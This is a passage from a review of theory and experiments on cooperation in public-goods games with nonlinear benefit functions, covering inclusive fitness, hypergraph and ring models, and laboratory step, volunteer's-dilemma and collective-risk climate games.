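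Defenders of inclusive fitness, the traditional approach, reply that it handles nonlinear benefits well enough. Inclusive fitness counts the effects of an individual's behaviour on its own offspring, plus the effects on others' offspring weighted by relatedness. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) defend it mainly against a rival measure proposed by Fromhage and Jennions, which counts help received as well as help given. Wild and West show that the rival measure counts some offspring twice unless it is corrected in a way that leads back to inclusive fitness. They do not discuss van Veelen's rule or the condition of Allen and colleagues, but part of their paper concerns synergy.

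Suppose two cooperators receive an extra benefit d that neither could produce alone. Under weak selection, Wild and West assign half of d to the actor and half to the recipient. Leaving local competition aside, cooperation is favoured if

−(c − d/2) + r(b + d/2) > 0

where b is again the benefit to the partner. For siblings without dominance, this equal split agrees exactly with collective relatedness. The pair's value of 3/8 is the average of 1/2 for oneself and 1/4 for a sibling.

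Wild and West analyse only pairs, and equal splitting is not exact for larger groups. For an all-or-nothing good among three siblings, equal splitting would give each individual a third of the joint effect and an average weight of 32/96, instead of the correct 31/96. The predicted threshold would be 1.50 instead of 1.55. For five siblings it would be 1.67 instead of 1.77, an error of about 6 per cent. Equal splitting always gives the threshold for a linear benefit function, so it misses any effect of the function's shape.

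The traditional approach is better justified if mutations change behaviour only slightly. Allen and colleagues show that the joint effect of k individuals then shrinks with the k-th power of the change, so individual effects dominate and their condition reduces to ordinary inclusive fitness. Wild and West argue that evolution usually proceeds by such small changes, at least towards complex traits like the division of labour in termite colonies. For a step good that one cooperator cannot produce alone, the result depends on the size of the mutations, because a large mutation can start cooperation from zero in a big enough family but small ones cannot.

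## Networks and overlapping groups

Cooperators can meet one another more often than chance would predict, even without family ties. People and microbes interact mostly with those nearby, so a strategy that spreads from neighbour to neighbour forms clusters. A cooperator in a cluster often has cooperating partners even when cooperators are rare in the population. Clustering usually lowers the cooperation threshold, but it helps cooperation far more with some shapes of the benefit function than with others.

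### Groups on a hypergraph

A hypergraph is a network whose links, called hyperedges, can each join any number of individuals instead of only two. Each hyperedge represents one group that plays one game, so someone who belongs to a football team, a choir and a parents' committee is on three hyperedges. In the simplest models, everyone belongs to k groups of n members, cooperates in all of them or in none, and receives the sum of the payoffs. A cooperator contributes c in each group.

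Most of the models below use death-birth updating. A random individual dies or gives up its strategy, and those who share a group with it compete for the vacant place. Selection is weak, so higher payoffs only slightly improve a competitor's chances.

For linear benefits, Guo, Meng and Li (2025), in *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions*, explain the threshold by comparing a cooperator and a defector who compete for the same place. The cooperator pays kc and gets back b/n from its own contribution in each of its k groups. It also has better company, because neighbours often hold copies of the same strategy. Leaving out the vacant place, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its co-players than a defector has, and this partner adds another b/n. The cooperator therefore does better if (k + 1)b/n > kc, or

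b/c > kn/(k + 1)

The advantage is one extra partner in total, regardless of the number of groups each individual belongs to (k), so it matters less as k grows. For groups of five, the threshold is 3.33 if everyone belongs to two groups and 4 if everyone belongs to four. It approaches 5, the mixed-population value, as k increases. Guo and colleagues derive this rule by pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours share a strategy and ignores closed loops in the network. They also give a formula for any hypergraph, which agreed with their simulations of 48 individuals.

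### A ring of players

A short calculation covers every benefit function when the players are arranged on a ring. Suppose each player copies only its two neighbors, and every n consecutive players form a group. The descendants of a single cooperator then always occupy one unbroken stretch of the ring, which can grow or shrink only at its ends.

Two events can move an end. If the last cooperator's place falls vacant, the cooperator behind it competes with the first defector. If the first defector's place falls vacant, the last cooperator competes with the second defector. The stretch tends to grow if the last two cooperators together earn more than the first two defectors. Among the groups that straddle the boundary, there is exactly one with each number of cooperators from 1 to n − 1. When the benefits from all the groups are added up, most of them cancel, which leaves

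3b + B(n − 1) − B(1) > 2nc

This condition is exact for a large ring under weak selection. It applies to absolute and relative success alike, because the boundary looks the same whether the stretch is short or long. For groups of five, the thresholds compare with those of a large mixed population as follows:

| Shape | Mixed, absolute success | Mixed, relative success | Ring, both |
|---|---|---|---|
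| m = 1 (volunteer's dilemma) | 3 | 5 | 3.33 |
| m = 2 | 3.75 | 5 | 2.5 |
| m = 3 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| m = 4 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| m = 5 (all-or-nothing) | 15 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Linear | 5 | 5 | 2.78 |

At b = 4c, cooperation has relative success under every shape on the ring but under none in a mixed population. The ring helps cooperation most when the good is all-or-nothing, because everyone in a group inside the stretch of cooperators contributes. Only the volunteer's dilemma has a higher threshold for absolute success on the ring than in a mixed population, because clustering puts several volunteers into groups that need only one.

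The formula agrees with earlier results for particular cases. In *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each*, Li, Wu and Wang (2013) found a threshold of 1.8 for a linear good in groups of three on a ring. They also cited an exact result for linear goods in groups of any size, b/c > 2n/(4 − 2/n).

### Groups of three on larger networks

On most networks, clusters have irregular edges, where groups can contain many different mixes of cooperators and defectors. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) extends pair approximation to these groups. The method tracks how often a cooperator's group, or a defector's, contains each possible number of cooperators among its other members. Under weak selection, these frequencies settle long before the overall share of cooperators changes much.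 They can therefore be written as functions of that share, so the method only has to follow the share itself, which drifts up and down at random with a slight bias. The size and direction of the bias give the fixation probability.

For groups of three, Sheng and colleagues state the condition for absolute success as an inequality between the payoffs of cooperators and defectors. Putting in B(j + 1) − c for a cooperator with j cooperating co-players and B(j) for a defector, and then dividing by k + 1, turns it into

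(2k − 3)²B(1) + (4k² − 9)B(2) + (4k² + 3)B(3) > 12k²(2k − 1)c/(k + 1)

If everyone belongs to two groups, this is B(1) + 7B(2) + 19B(3) > 48c. The volunteer's dilemma has B(1) = B(2) = B(3) = b, so it requires 27b > 48c, or b/c > 1.78. For the all-or-nothing good, only B(3) differs from zero, and the condition is 19b > 48c, or b/c > 2.53. The linear good has B(1) = b/3 and B(2) = 2b/3, which gives 24b > 48c and reproduces the threshold of 2 from the simpler argument. The same substitutions for other values of k give:

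| Shape, groups of three | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 | Limit for large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 (volunteer's dilemma) | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.91 | 2 |
| Concave, w = 1/2 | 1.88 | 2.09 | 2.29 | 2.47 |
| m = 2 | 1.85 | 2.20 | 2.61 | 3 |
| Linear | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.73 | 3 |
| Convex, w = 2 | 2.17 | 2.86 | 3.39 | 3.82 |
| m = 3 (all-or-nothing) | 2.53 | 4.01 | 5.14 | 6 |

In the limit, the three benefits have equal weights, which is the average-benefit rule for mixed populations. The all-or-nothing good then needs three times the ratio that the volunteer's dilemma needs. When each individual belongs to two groups, it needs only 1.4 times the ratio for the volunteer's dilemma.

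The gap narrows because a rare cooperator on a sparse network often shares its groups with other cooperators. In a large mixed population, its groups contain no other cooperators, so early success depends mainly on what the first contribution adds. With k = 2, Sheng and colleagues' formulas give a rare cooperator zero, one or two cooperating co-players in a group, each with probability one third. With k = 3 the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and with k = 10 they are about 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. On a sparse network, the second and third steps of the benefit function therefore matter from the start. The weights on the three steps are 27, 26 and 19 for k = 2, but approach the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 as k grows.

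For benefits in which each further cooperator adds w times as much as the one before, the threshold in closed form is

b/c > 12k²(2k − 1)(1 + w + w²) / {(k + 1)[3(2k − 1)² + (8k² − 6)w + (4k² + 3)w²]}

Sheng and colleagues write this formula in terms of the value of the first cooperator's contribution instead of the full-group benefit. On that scale, increasing returns lower the threshold. With k = 2, the first contribution must be worth 3.22c if w = 1/2, but only 0.93c if w = 2. Much of that difference arises because a larger w makes the whole good more valuable. When the full-group benefit is held fixed, the threshold is higher for w = 2 than for w = 1/2, as the table shows.

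They also suggest that network structure reduces the range of thresholds found by stability analysis in a mixed population to a single value. But there is still a single threshold in the limit where the structure disappears, so it results from using fixation under weak selection as the criterion, not from the network.

Sheng and colleagues checked the approximation by simulating 95 individuals who each belonged to two groups of three. They used two million runs for every estimate, and the results agreed closely with the approximation. The approximation also remained accurate on random hypergraphs, including some in which individuals belonged to different numbers of groups. An exact method requires solving a system of equations whose size grows as N^(n+1), which Sheng and colleagues consider infeasible for groups of four or more.

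### The shape returns for relative success

In a mixed population, the shape has no effect on relative success. On a hypergraph it has some. For a public good in groups of three, Sheng and colleagues' condition for relative success simplifies to

(8k² − 6k + 3)b + 3(2k − 3)[B(2) − B(1)] > 12k²(2k − 1)c/(k + 1)

Apart from b, the threshold depends only on the second step of the benefit function. With k = 2, the threshold is 1.85 if the good needs two cooperators, 2.00 if the benefit is linear, and 2.09 if the good needs one or three cooperators. As k grows, the term for the second step becomes negligible compared with the first, and all the thresholds approach 3.

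A rule in Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, explains why the cancellation fails. They compare a cooperator who has j cooperating co-players with a defector in the mirror-image group, where everyone has switched strategy. For a public good, cooperation has relative success under weak selection if

Σ σ_j [B(j + 1) − B(n − 1 − j) − c] > 0, summed over j = 0, …, n − 1

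The weights σ_j depend on the population's structure but not on the game. In a mixed population they are equal for every j below n − 1, so each intermediate benefit is added once and subtracted once, and cancels out. On a network, these weights usually differ from one another.

Peña and colleagues analyse networks on which everyone plays one game with all its neighbours. With three neighbours each, they estimate weights in the proportions 7, 31, 61 and 45, which give the condition

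5b + 6[B(3) − B(1)] > 16c

The threshold is then 1.45 for a good that needs two or three of the four group members, 2 for a linear good, and 3.2 for the volunteer's dilemma and the all-or-nothing good. In a large, well-mixed population it would be 4 for all of these goods. By this criterion, local structure therefore makes the threshold depend on the shape of the benefit function, and it favours intermediate provision points, as it did among siblings. Strategies compete where cooperators and defectors live side by side, and mixed groups are common there.

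The estimates assume a network without closed loops. They matched simulations on random networks, but cooperation needed a higher ratio than predicted on lattices and on rings with four or more neighbours, where a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. For the volunteer's dilemma with six or more neighbours, cooperation needed a higher ratio than in a mixed population.

### Increasing returns among neighbours

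Li and colleagues argue that increasing returns and local interaction each help cooperation, but that the combination can be worse than either alone. In their model, every player organises a game with its k neighbours and joins the games that those neighbours organise, so each group has k + 1 members. With slightly increasing returns, the ratio required for cooperation first rises with the number of neighbours and then falls towards zero, so a moderate number of neighbours is worst. They conclude that synergy works with strangers but not with neighbours.

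However, k changes group size as well as the number of neighbours, and their benefit-to-cost ratio counts only the first cooperator's contribution as the benefit. In a large group with increasing returns, later contributions are worth far more than the first. The average-benefit rule produces the same rise and fall in a large mixed population, where nobody has fixed neighbours. If each cooperator adds 5 per cent more than the one before, the first contribution must be worth 8.6c in groups of 10 and 18.8c in groups of 50, but only 0.55c in groups of 200. If b is instead the full-group benefit, the required b/c rises throughout, from 11 to 79 to 958.

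Sheng and colleagues hold group size fixed, and their threshold rises with k for both increasing and diminishing returns. Li and colleagues' own formula for the ring is consistent with this result. If each further cooperator in a group of three adds twice as much as the one before, the threshold for b is 1.83 on the ring and 3.82 in a mixed population. The newer formulas are therefore compatible with the older calculation but not with its interpretation. Shape and locality conflict most clearly in the volunteer's dilemma, where returns diminish as sharply as possible and clustered cooperators waste their contributions.

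### Who competes with whom

All these benefits of clustering depend on the updating rule. Under death-birth updating, the competitors for a vacant place often belong to different groups, so a good produced in one group can help its members compete with rivals in other groups. Under pairwise comparison, the two rivals share at least one group, and the neighbours who help one of them often help the other. On a large regular hypergraph, these effects cancel under weak selection, and the threshold for linear benefits returns to n.

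Llabrés and colleagues simulated 2,400 players using pairwise comparison, with each player belonging on average to six pairs and two groups of three. The second cooperator in a pair added half as much as the first, while each further cooperator in a group of three added one and a half times as much as the previous one. For this combination, their mixed-population equations predict stable coexistence when the first contribution to the pot is worth between 2.18c and 2.67c. When every player had the same number of groups of each size, the simulation results closely matched these predictions.

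A stronger contrast between pairs and threes can create a tipping point above the stable mixture. Suppose nine games in ten involve pairs with the same diminishing returns, and the rest involve threes in which each further cooperator adds three times as much as the one before. If the first contribution is worth 2.1c, the equations give a stable mixture with 9 per cent cooperators and a tipping point at 60 per cent, above which the population moves to full cooperation. A few cooperators can establish themselves, but they can't reach full cooperation unless something else raises their share above 60 per cent. Llabrés and colleagues found that the range of conditions in which the mixture and full cooperation are both stable shrinks as threes become more common.

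Larger departures appeared on scale-free hypergraphs, where most players belong to few groups and a few hubs belong to very many. Cooperation became common at lower ratios, and its level sometimes jumped instead of rising smoothly. In some cases, two different mixtures of cooperators and defectors persisted alongside full cooperation or full defection. Cooperation spread at much lower ratios than in a mixed population when the first 5 per cent of cooperators occupied the hubs, but needed higher ratios when they occupied the least connected positions. These results come from simulations of particular curves, and no formula yet covers them.

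Even for linear goods, an uneven network can strongly affect the threshold for cooperation. Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derive the weak-selection threshold for any network on which each individual forms a group with its neighbours. On a star, with one hub and any number of leaves, the multiplier must exceed 4 under death-birth updating. When the hub dies, only the leaves compete to replace it. They all receive the same benefit from the hub's group, so contributing there gives a leaf no advantage over the others. In its own group of two, a leaf gets back half of its multiplied contribution, and this must exceed the total it contributes to the two groups. Wang and Su also examined all 12,111 networks with three to eight members. A high enough multiplier favoured cooperation on every network except those in which everyone neighbours everyone else,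 where each group includes the whole population.

Network structure can reduce cooperation when players adjust their behaviour through local comparisons. In Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), *Threshold Games and Cooperation on Multiplayer Graphs*, 300 simulated players each had a probability of cooperating, which they adjusted after comparing the average payoffs of the cooperators and defectors they had met. The benefit was a step function. Most networks supported less cooperation than full mixing, and networks with only short-range connections supported the least. Mikkelsen and Bach suggest that players in tightly knit neighbourhoods behave as if they belonged to a much smaller mixed population, where the threshold is higher.

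Sheng and colleagues found that the threshold for cooperation also rose when players gave extra weight to whichever strategy was more common in a group, because a rare strategy is usually in the minority. The threshold fell when players preferred rare strategies.

### Joint help for one member

In the joint action from the previous sections, one target receives b only if all n members of a group pay c. Allen and colleagues ask which individuals on a network a group would help in this way. Their network results assume unconditional costs, death-birth updating and weak selection. They calculate collective relatedness directly from the possible lines of descent on each network, so they don't need pair approximation.

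On a large ring, a stretch of n players (n ≥ 4) can evolve to help one of its two end members if the benefit b exceeds twice the total cost nc. To help a player next to one of the ends, b must exceed four times the total cost. No benefit is large enough to favour helping members further inside, because their closest competitors are just as likely to carry the cooperative allele, so the help does not spread it. If all n members receive b from the same action, the benefits to the two end members and the two players next to them count for 1.5b in total. The condition is then 1.5b > nc, or b/c > 2n/3, which is the ring threshold for an all-or-nothing public good.

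Helping a well-connected target can evolve even when the benefit to the target, b, is less than the total cost. In a "windmill" network, many small clusters, called blades, share a central hub. Helping the hub can evolve in a blade if b times the number of blades exceeds seven times the total cost. With 70 blades, b only has to be just over a tenth of the cost. The hub neighbours everyone, so its strategy has many chances to spread. If the target is within the blade instead, b must exceed the total cost by 37 per cent.

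Allen and colleagues modelled a more realistic layout by scattering 16 points at random in a square, linking neighbouring points, and dividing the network into local communities. They repeated this 50 times. Compared with a mixed population, the spatial structure made communities more likely to help 86 per cent of their members. The other 14 per cent tended to live away from the community's edge. The structure also favoured helping 17 per cent of outsiders, nearly all of them immediate neighbours, but it favoured harming 68 per cent of outsiders. Clustering therefore doesn't promote generosity in general, even when the action and its total cost are the same.

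### Steepness and position on a lattice

In the formulas so far, players either cooperate or don't. Chen, Szolnoki and colleagues (2012) simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice who could give any amount from 0 to 1 (*Impact of generalized benefit functions on the evolution of cooperation*). Each player belonged to five overlapping groups of five. The benefit was an S-shaped function of the group's total contribution, and the researchers varied its steepness and the position of its steepest point. Players were very likely to copy neighbours who earned more, so selection was not weak.

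Average contributions were highest when the benefit function was steepest at an intermediate total contribution. If the steepest point came too early, groups received most of the good with little effort, and if it came too late, they received little of it however much they gave. As the cost of contributing rose, the steepest point that produced the highest contributions moved to lower totals.

An intermediate steepness also did best, but this result depends partly on how the curve is defined. In the main version, a very gentle curve is almost flat, so everyone gets about half the maximum benefit even if nobody contributes. Contributing more then adds almost nothing, and defection wins for a reason that has little to do with curvature. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with the curve that Archetti and Scheuring use, which always rises from zero to b and becomes linear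 when it is gentle. At b = 10c, contributions fell steadily as the curve became steeper. At b = 5c, an intermediate steepness was again best.

The change makes sense given the linear threshold. In groups of five, a linear good with b = 10c already returns more than c to each contributor for their own contribution, so a steeper curve doesn't help. At b = 5c the linear good only breaks even, and a steeper section of the curve can make contributions near it worthwhile.

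Lower contributions can still serve a group well, however. When the benefit curve was almost a step at a total contribution of 2.5, players who gave 0.55 displaced both those who gave 0.1 and those who gave 1. Five players giving 0.55 contribute 2.75 in total, enough to produce nearly all of the good, so giving more would add almost no benefit. Measured by average contribution, this outcome is barely more than half cooperative, although the group gets almost the full benefit for little more than half of what five players giving 1 would contribute.

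## Laboratory experiments with people under step and linear returns

The simulated players in the previous sections copied others who earned more. People in a laboratory can also read the rules, guess what the others will do, and care about what happens to the others. Experimenters usually give each group member money or tokens and let them decide in private how much to put into a common pot. In a step game, the provision point is therefore often a total amount instead of a number of contributors. The benefit may be avoiding a loss. If the group misses the provision point, contributors lose what they put in unless the game has a money-back guarantee.

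### The same loss, gradually or all at once

Most linear and step games in the laboratory differ in the size of the benefit as well as its shape. Kas, Hardisty and Handgraaf (2021), in *Steady steps versus sudden shifts*, compared two games in which full cooperation brought the group the same benefit. At the University of British Columbia, 120 people played in groups of three as owners of lakeside businesses. In the basic version, each player had 30 tokens of pollution per round. Cleaning up a token cost its owner $1 million in game money, while dumping it in the lake had no direct cost. In the linear game, each dumped token cost the group $2 million, split equally among its members. In the step game, the group paid $180 million if it dumped more than 45 of its 90 tokens, and nothing otherwise.

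In both games, dumping everything cost each member $60 million, and avoiding this loss by cleaning up everything cost each member $30 million. The ratio b/c was therefore 2 for both shapes. (The real stakes were small: every $50 million in the game took ten cents off a payment of $15.)

A player in the linear game who cleans up a token pays $1 million and saves $0.67 million. In the step game, if three players clean up 15 tokens each, they each pay $15 million and avoid a loss of $60 million, and none of them can profit by cleaning up less. People cleaned up about 12 per cent of their tokens in the linear game and 35 per cent in the step game. In a second experiment, 129 people played only the step game and cleaned up about 36 per cent. They did no worse when three players could not divide the provision point equally.

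Still, the groups needed 50 per cent to avoid the loss, and in the second experiment they reached it in only about half of the rounds. The provision point was also fairly low, since the group could get the whole benefit for half the cost of full cooperation. We therefore can't infer from this result how people would treat an all-or-nothing good with the same b.

Kas and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference. The first is that cooperating in a step game can be in a player's own interest. Players in the step game were 9 percentage points more likely to clean up more than half of their tokens if doing so would have saved the group in the previous round. In the linear game, the same situation made no clear difference. The second is that people can infer their fair share from a provision point. If so, members of the same group should have made more similar choices in the step game,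 but they did not.

### Reciprocity and coordination

*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison, in which more than 1,600 students in Beijing played in fixed pairs or groups of four for at least 20 rounds. In the linear game for two equal players, each token contributed returned 0.8 tokens to each player, and pairs contributed about 70 per cent of their tokens. In the step game, each player received 20 tokens if the pair contributed at least half of its 48 tokens.

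These two games do not compare step and linear returns at the same b, because full contributions earned each player 38.4 tokens in the linear game. In the linear game, players gave more after their partner had given more, but in the step game this relationship was weak or negative. When one partner gives more in a step game, the other has less of the provision point left to cover, so matching the increase would waste money.

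Pairs in the step game most often settled on each contributing half their tokens. They failed more often if one player started with three times as many tokens as the other, especially in the first few rounds. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang suggest that such players disagreed about whether fairness meant giving equal amounts or equal shares of what they had. In the linear game, by contrast, groups gained most when the richer players were also more productive.

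Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson (2025), in *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, also found less reciprocity when a good had a provision point. They recruited 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines to play in groups of four for 20 rounds. The control groups played a linear game with a multiplier of 1.6. Other groups played the same game with an added risk of disaster. Each round might be checked, and a group that had contributed less than 60 of its 80 units in that round could then lose its accumulated earnings. Contributions were 27 per cent higher with this risk, and they rose over time, while those in the control groups fell. But because the risk was added to the linear returns, the increase reflects a larger total benefit from contributing as well as a different shape of the benefit function.

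Reciprocity can give a linear game something like a tipping point even though its payoffs have none. If people match what others gave, a group that starts generously may stay generous, while one that starts with low contributions may not recover. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), 2,591 adults from 134 Honduran villages played a linear game in fixed groups of five for ten rounds. The groups separated into lasting high and low levels of cooperation.

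Average contributions also vary between linear experiments. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Zelmer found an average of 38 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the lake game and 70 per cent among the Beijing pairs. This range is wider than the gap between the linear and step games of Kas and colleagues, so comparing a linear game from one laboratory with a step game from another is a poor way to measure the effect of shape.

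### How many contributors a group needs

In step games, the step return is the group's total benefit divided by the total contribution needed to produce it. If m of the n players must each contribute c, and every player then receives b, the step return is nb/(mc). With n = 5, m = 3 and b = 4c, it is 6.7. People contribute more when the step return is higher, just as they do in linear games when the multiplier is higher, but groups typically reach the provision point only about 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

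If b stays fixed, raising the provision point lowers the step return, but it also means that fewer group members can free ride if the good is to be provided. In *Neural computations underlying strategic social decision-making in groups*, people in groups of five contributed more often when the good needed four contributors than when it needed two. The stable share of cooperators in a very large population is also higher when four are needed.

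Discussion can settle who should pay for a step good. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) let members of small groups talk before deciding whether to contribute a fixed sum. The groups specified exactly which members should contribute. If exactly m people agree to pay, each knows that the good depends on their contribution, and each gains b − c by keeping the agreement. Members have no such incentive with a linear good, because a player who breaks the agreement always saves more than they lose.

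Expectations matter even without discussion. *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration* tested provision points of 2, 4 and 5 with 191 people, who also estimated what others would do. In some conditions, players could choose a separate individual option instead of the group game. Having this option made people more optimistic and helped groups collaborate.

### Refunds and fair shares

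A player may refuse to contribute to a step good because the group might fail even with their contribution, or because it might succeed without it. A money-back guarantee removes only the first reason. *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) compared this guarantee with a "fair share" rule, which removes only the second reason by making everyone pay if the group succeeds. In three experiments, the guarantee produced no more contributions than the ordinary game, but the fair-share rule produced significantly more.

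The gains from switching help to explain this. For five players with m = 3 and b = 4c, they are, in units of c:

| Rule | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | −1 | −1 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Money back after failure | 0 | 0 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Fair share after success | −1 | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |

In a very large mixed population, the guarantee removes the tipping point at 29 per cent cooperators but raises the stable share of cooperators only from 71 to 73 per cent. Under the fair-share rule, any population that starts above 27 per cent moves to full cooperation. Among people who are already fairly willing to contribute, a guarantee should therefore make little difference, but a fair-share rule can increase cooperation substantially.

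Dawes and colleagues expected the guarantee to undermine itself, because people who think it will persuade enough others to contribute have less reason to contribute themselves. Participants' expectations of each other gave this idea some support, but Dawes and colleagues concluded that a full explanation must also include people's motives.

Despite their result, refunds may still help in some games. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson list refund guarantees among the conditions that earlier experiments linked to success in step games. Differences in the provision point may explain part of the disagreement. In an all-or-nothing game, the fear of failure is the only selfish reason to hold back, so a guarantee should help most when the provision point is close to the group size.

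### Volunteers in small and large groups

A refund is irrelevant in the volunteer's dilemma because one contribution is always enough, and the difficulty is deciding who volunteers. In a very large population, or among players who all volunteer with the same probability, the equilibrium rate of volunteering is 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), where c is the cost of volunteering, b is the benefit to each player and n is the group size. This rate falls quickly as groups grow.

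Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested this prediction with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each made one decision in a group of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone volunteered, every member received €10, and each volunteer paid €5 or €8. The shares of volunteers were:

| Group size | Cost €5, observed | Cost €5, equilibrium | Cost €8, observed | Cost €8, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
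| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

The equilibrium prediction was almost exactly right for groups of three at the lower cost, but people in large groups volunteered many times more often than predicted. Cost had a clear effect only in groups of three, where 67 per cent of groups had a volunteer when volunteering cost €5 and 41 per cent did when it cost €8. Every larger group had at least one volunteer.

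This excess was wasteful, but it still left the group better off than equilibrium play would have. In the group of 103 with the lower cost, 22 people paid €5 each for something that one of them could have provided. After these costs, the group earned €920, compared with an expected €515 in equilibrium and €1,025 with a single volunteer.

In equilibrium, larger groups are also slightly more likely to have no volunteer. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play repeatedly in groups of 2 to 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were less likely than smaller ones to have no volunteer. Goeree and colleagues can explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices. A small amount is enough in a large group. If each person volunteers with a probability of 5 per cent, a group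 of 100 has no volunteer less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Collective risk with a known provision point

In 2008, Milinski and colleagues introduced a step game in which groups try to prevent a loss, as a simple model of dangerous climate change. In the usual version, each of six players starts with 40 units of money and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes at least 120 in total, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, players lose their remaining money with a probability they know from the start, as *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* explains.

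If everyone contributes 20, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40 times the probability of escaping the loss. Cooperation is therefore better for the group only if the risk of loss is above one half. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson report that groups in earlier experiments succeeded more often when the risk was higher. In their own game, contributions were similar when the risk of a check was 10 or 40 per cent, and higher when it was 70 or 100 per cent.

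In these games, contributing costs little when the group fails, because a player who then loses everything would have lost the contributed unit anyway. These games therefore favour cooperation more than a step game in which, if the group fails, contributors lose their full stake and non-contributors keep theirs.

When players know the provision point, many groups contribute close to that amount. Control groups in *Cooperative climate action under background risk* contributed an average of 121.88 tokens when they needed 120. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's (2025) *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, nine out of ten groups reached a known provision point of $120. Players in that experiment could announce targets and make non-binding pledges twice during the game, which probably helped. Those in groups that fell short were certain to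 lose 90 per cent of their remaining money.

### When nobody knows where the step is

Uncertainty about the provision point turns a step into a graded expected benefit. If the good appears at m contributors but players know only the probability of each m, the expected benefit of having j contributors is

b × (probability that m is at most j)

The (k+1)th contributor therefore adds b times the probability that the provision point is exactly k + 1. If m is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5, each contributor in a group of five adds b/5. The expected benefit function is then exactly linear, and at b = 4c every contributor who cares only about expected earnings loses 0.2c, as in the linear game. If m is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, the second, third and fourth contributors each add b/3, which is more than c, so it is an equilibrium for four people to contribute. Uncertainty about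 the provision point rules out contributions in equilibrium when it spreads the benefit so thinly that no single contribution is worth its cost.

Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, call the boundary between these cases a dividing line. They tested it in groups of ten, whose members exchanged proposals and pledges and then each made one contribution decision. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. Each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than the provision point, which averaged 150. At that average, the group needed 50 of the €1 chips even if everyone bought all the cheap ones.

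After its €0.05 return, an expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95. If the provision point is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of w chips, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the buyer. The dividing line is therefore at a range of about 16 chips. There were ten groups in each condition:

| Provision point | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
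|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it completes the total | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0% |

Cooperation failed where the calculation predicts it should, although even a narrow range halved the success rate. Another €1 chip was worth buying for the group in every condition. Even in the widest range, it gave the ten players together €0.50 in direct returns and €1.50 in protection. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, which reports an earlier experiment, describes this as a coordination game turning back into a prisoners' dilemma. It also found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. If a loss might be €10 or €20 instead of €15, the average loss is the same and the step stays where it is.

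In repeated games, people have given much more than this kind of calculation predicts. Hurlstone and colleagues compared the known provision point of $120 with one that was equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $240. If the group contributes Q in total, its expected remaining money is

(240 − Q)(0.1 + 0.9Q/240)

which is highest at Q = $106.67. A self-interested player considers only their own sixth of the money, and if all players do this, the group contributes just $11.42. The groups actually gave $101.40 on average, compared with $119 when they knew the provision point. An earlier experiment with the same two conditions, *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), had produced almost identical averages in euros, 101.4 and 121.2.

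Uncertainty reduced contributions to roughly the level that was best for the group, rather than to the selfish level. The chance of avoiding the loss still fell sharply. Only 30 per cent of groups reached $120, and a contribution of $101.40 gives a 42 per cent chance of success when the provision point can be anywhere up to $240.

If groups aim for the best total for the group, uncertainty about the provision point need not reduce contributions. The same three researchers tested this with 750 people in groups of five, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. When the provision point was between 50 and 150 tokens, the best total was 119, above the average provision point of 100. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in groups that knew they needed exactly 100. When the range was 100 to 200, the best total was 144, slightly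 below the average of 150, and contributions were significantly lower than with a known provision point of 150.

Uncertainty about the threshold can increase contributions. In one condition of Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, a group needed somewhere between 50 and 70 units to pass a check, and people gave more than when they needed exactly 60. Each extra unit cost its contributor 0.6 after the linear return and reduced the risk of losing everything by about 1.9 percentage points. Contributing was therefore worthwhile once a player had about 32 units to lose, after roughly two rounds. Contributions rose towards 70, the amount that guaranteed the group would pass.

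As the calculation predicts, people in these experiments respond to how much of the benefit each contribution can secure. But the results don't fit its assumption that people consider only their own share of that benefit. Cooperation may have held up better in the repeated games because players could see whether others kept their pledges, which they couldn't do in Barrett and Dannenberg's one-off game.

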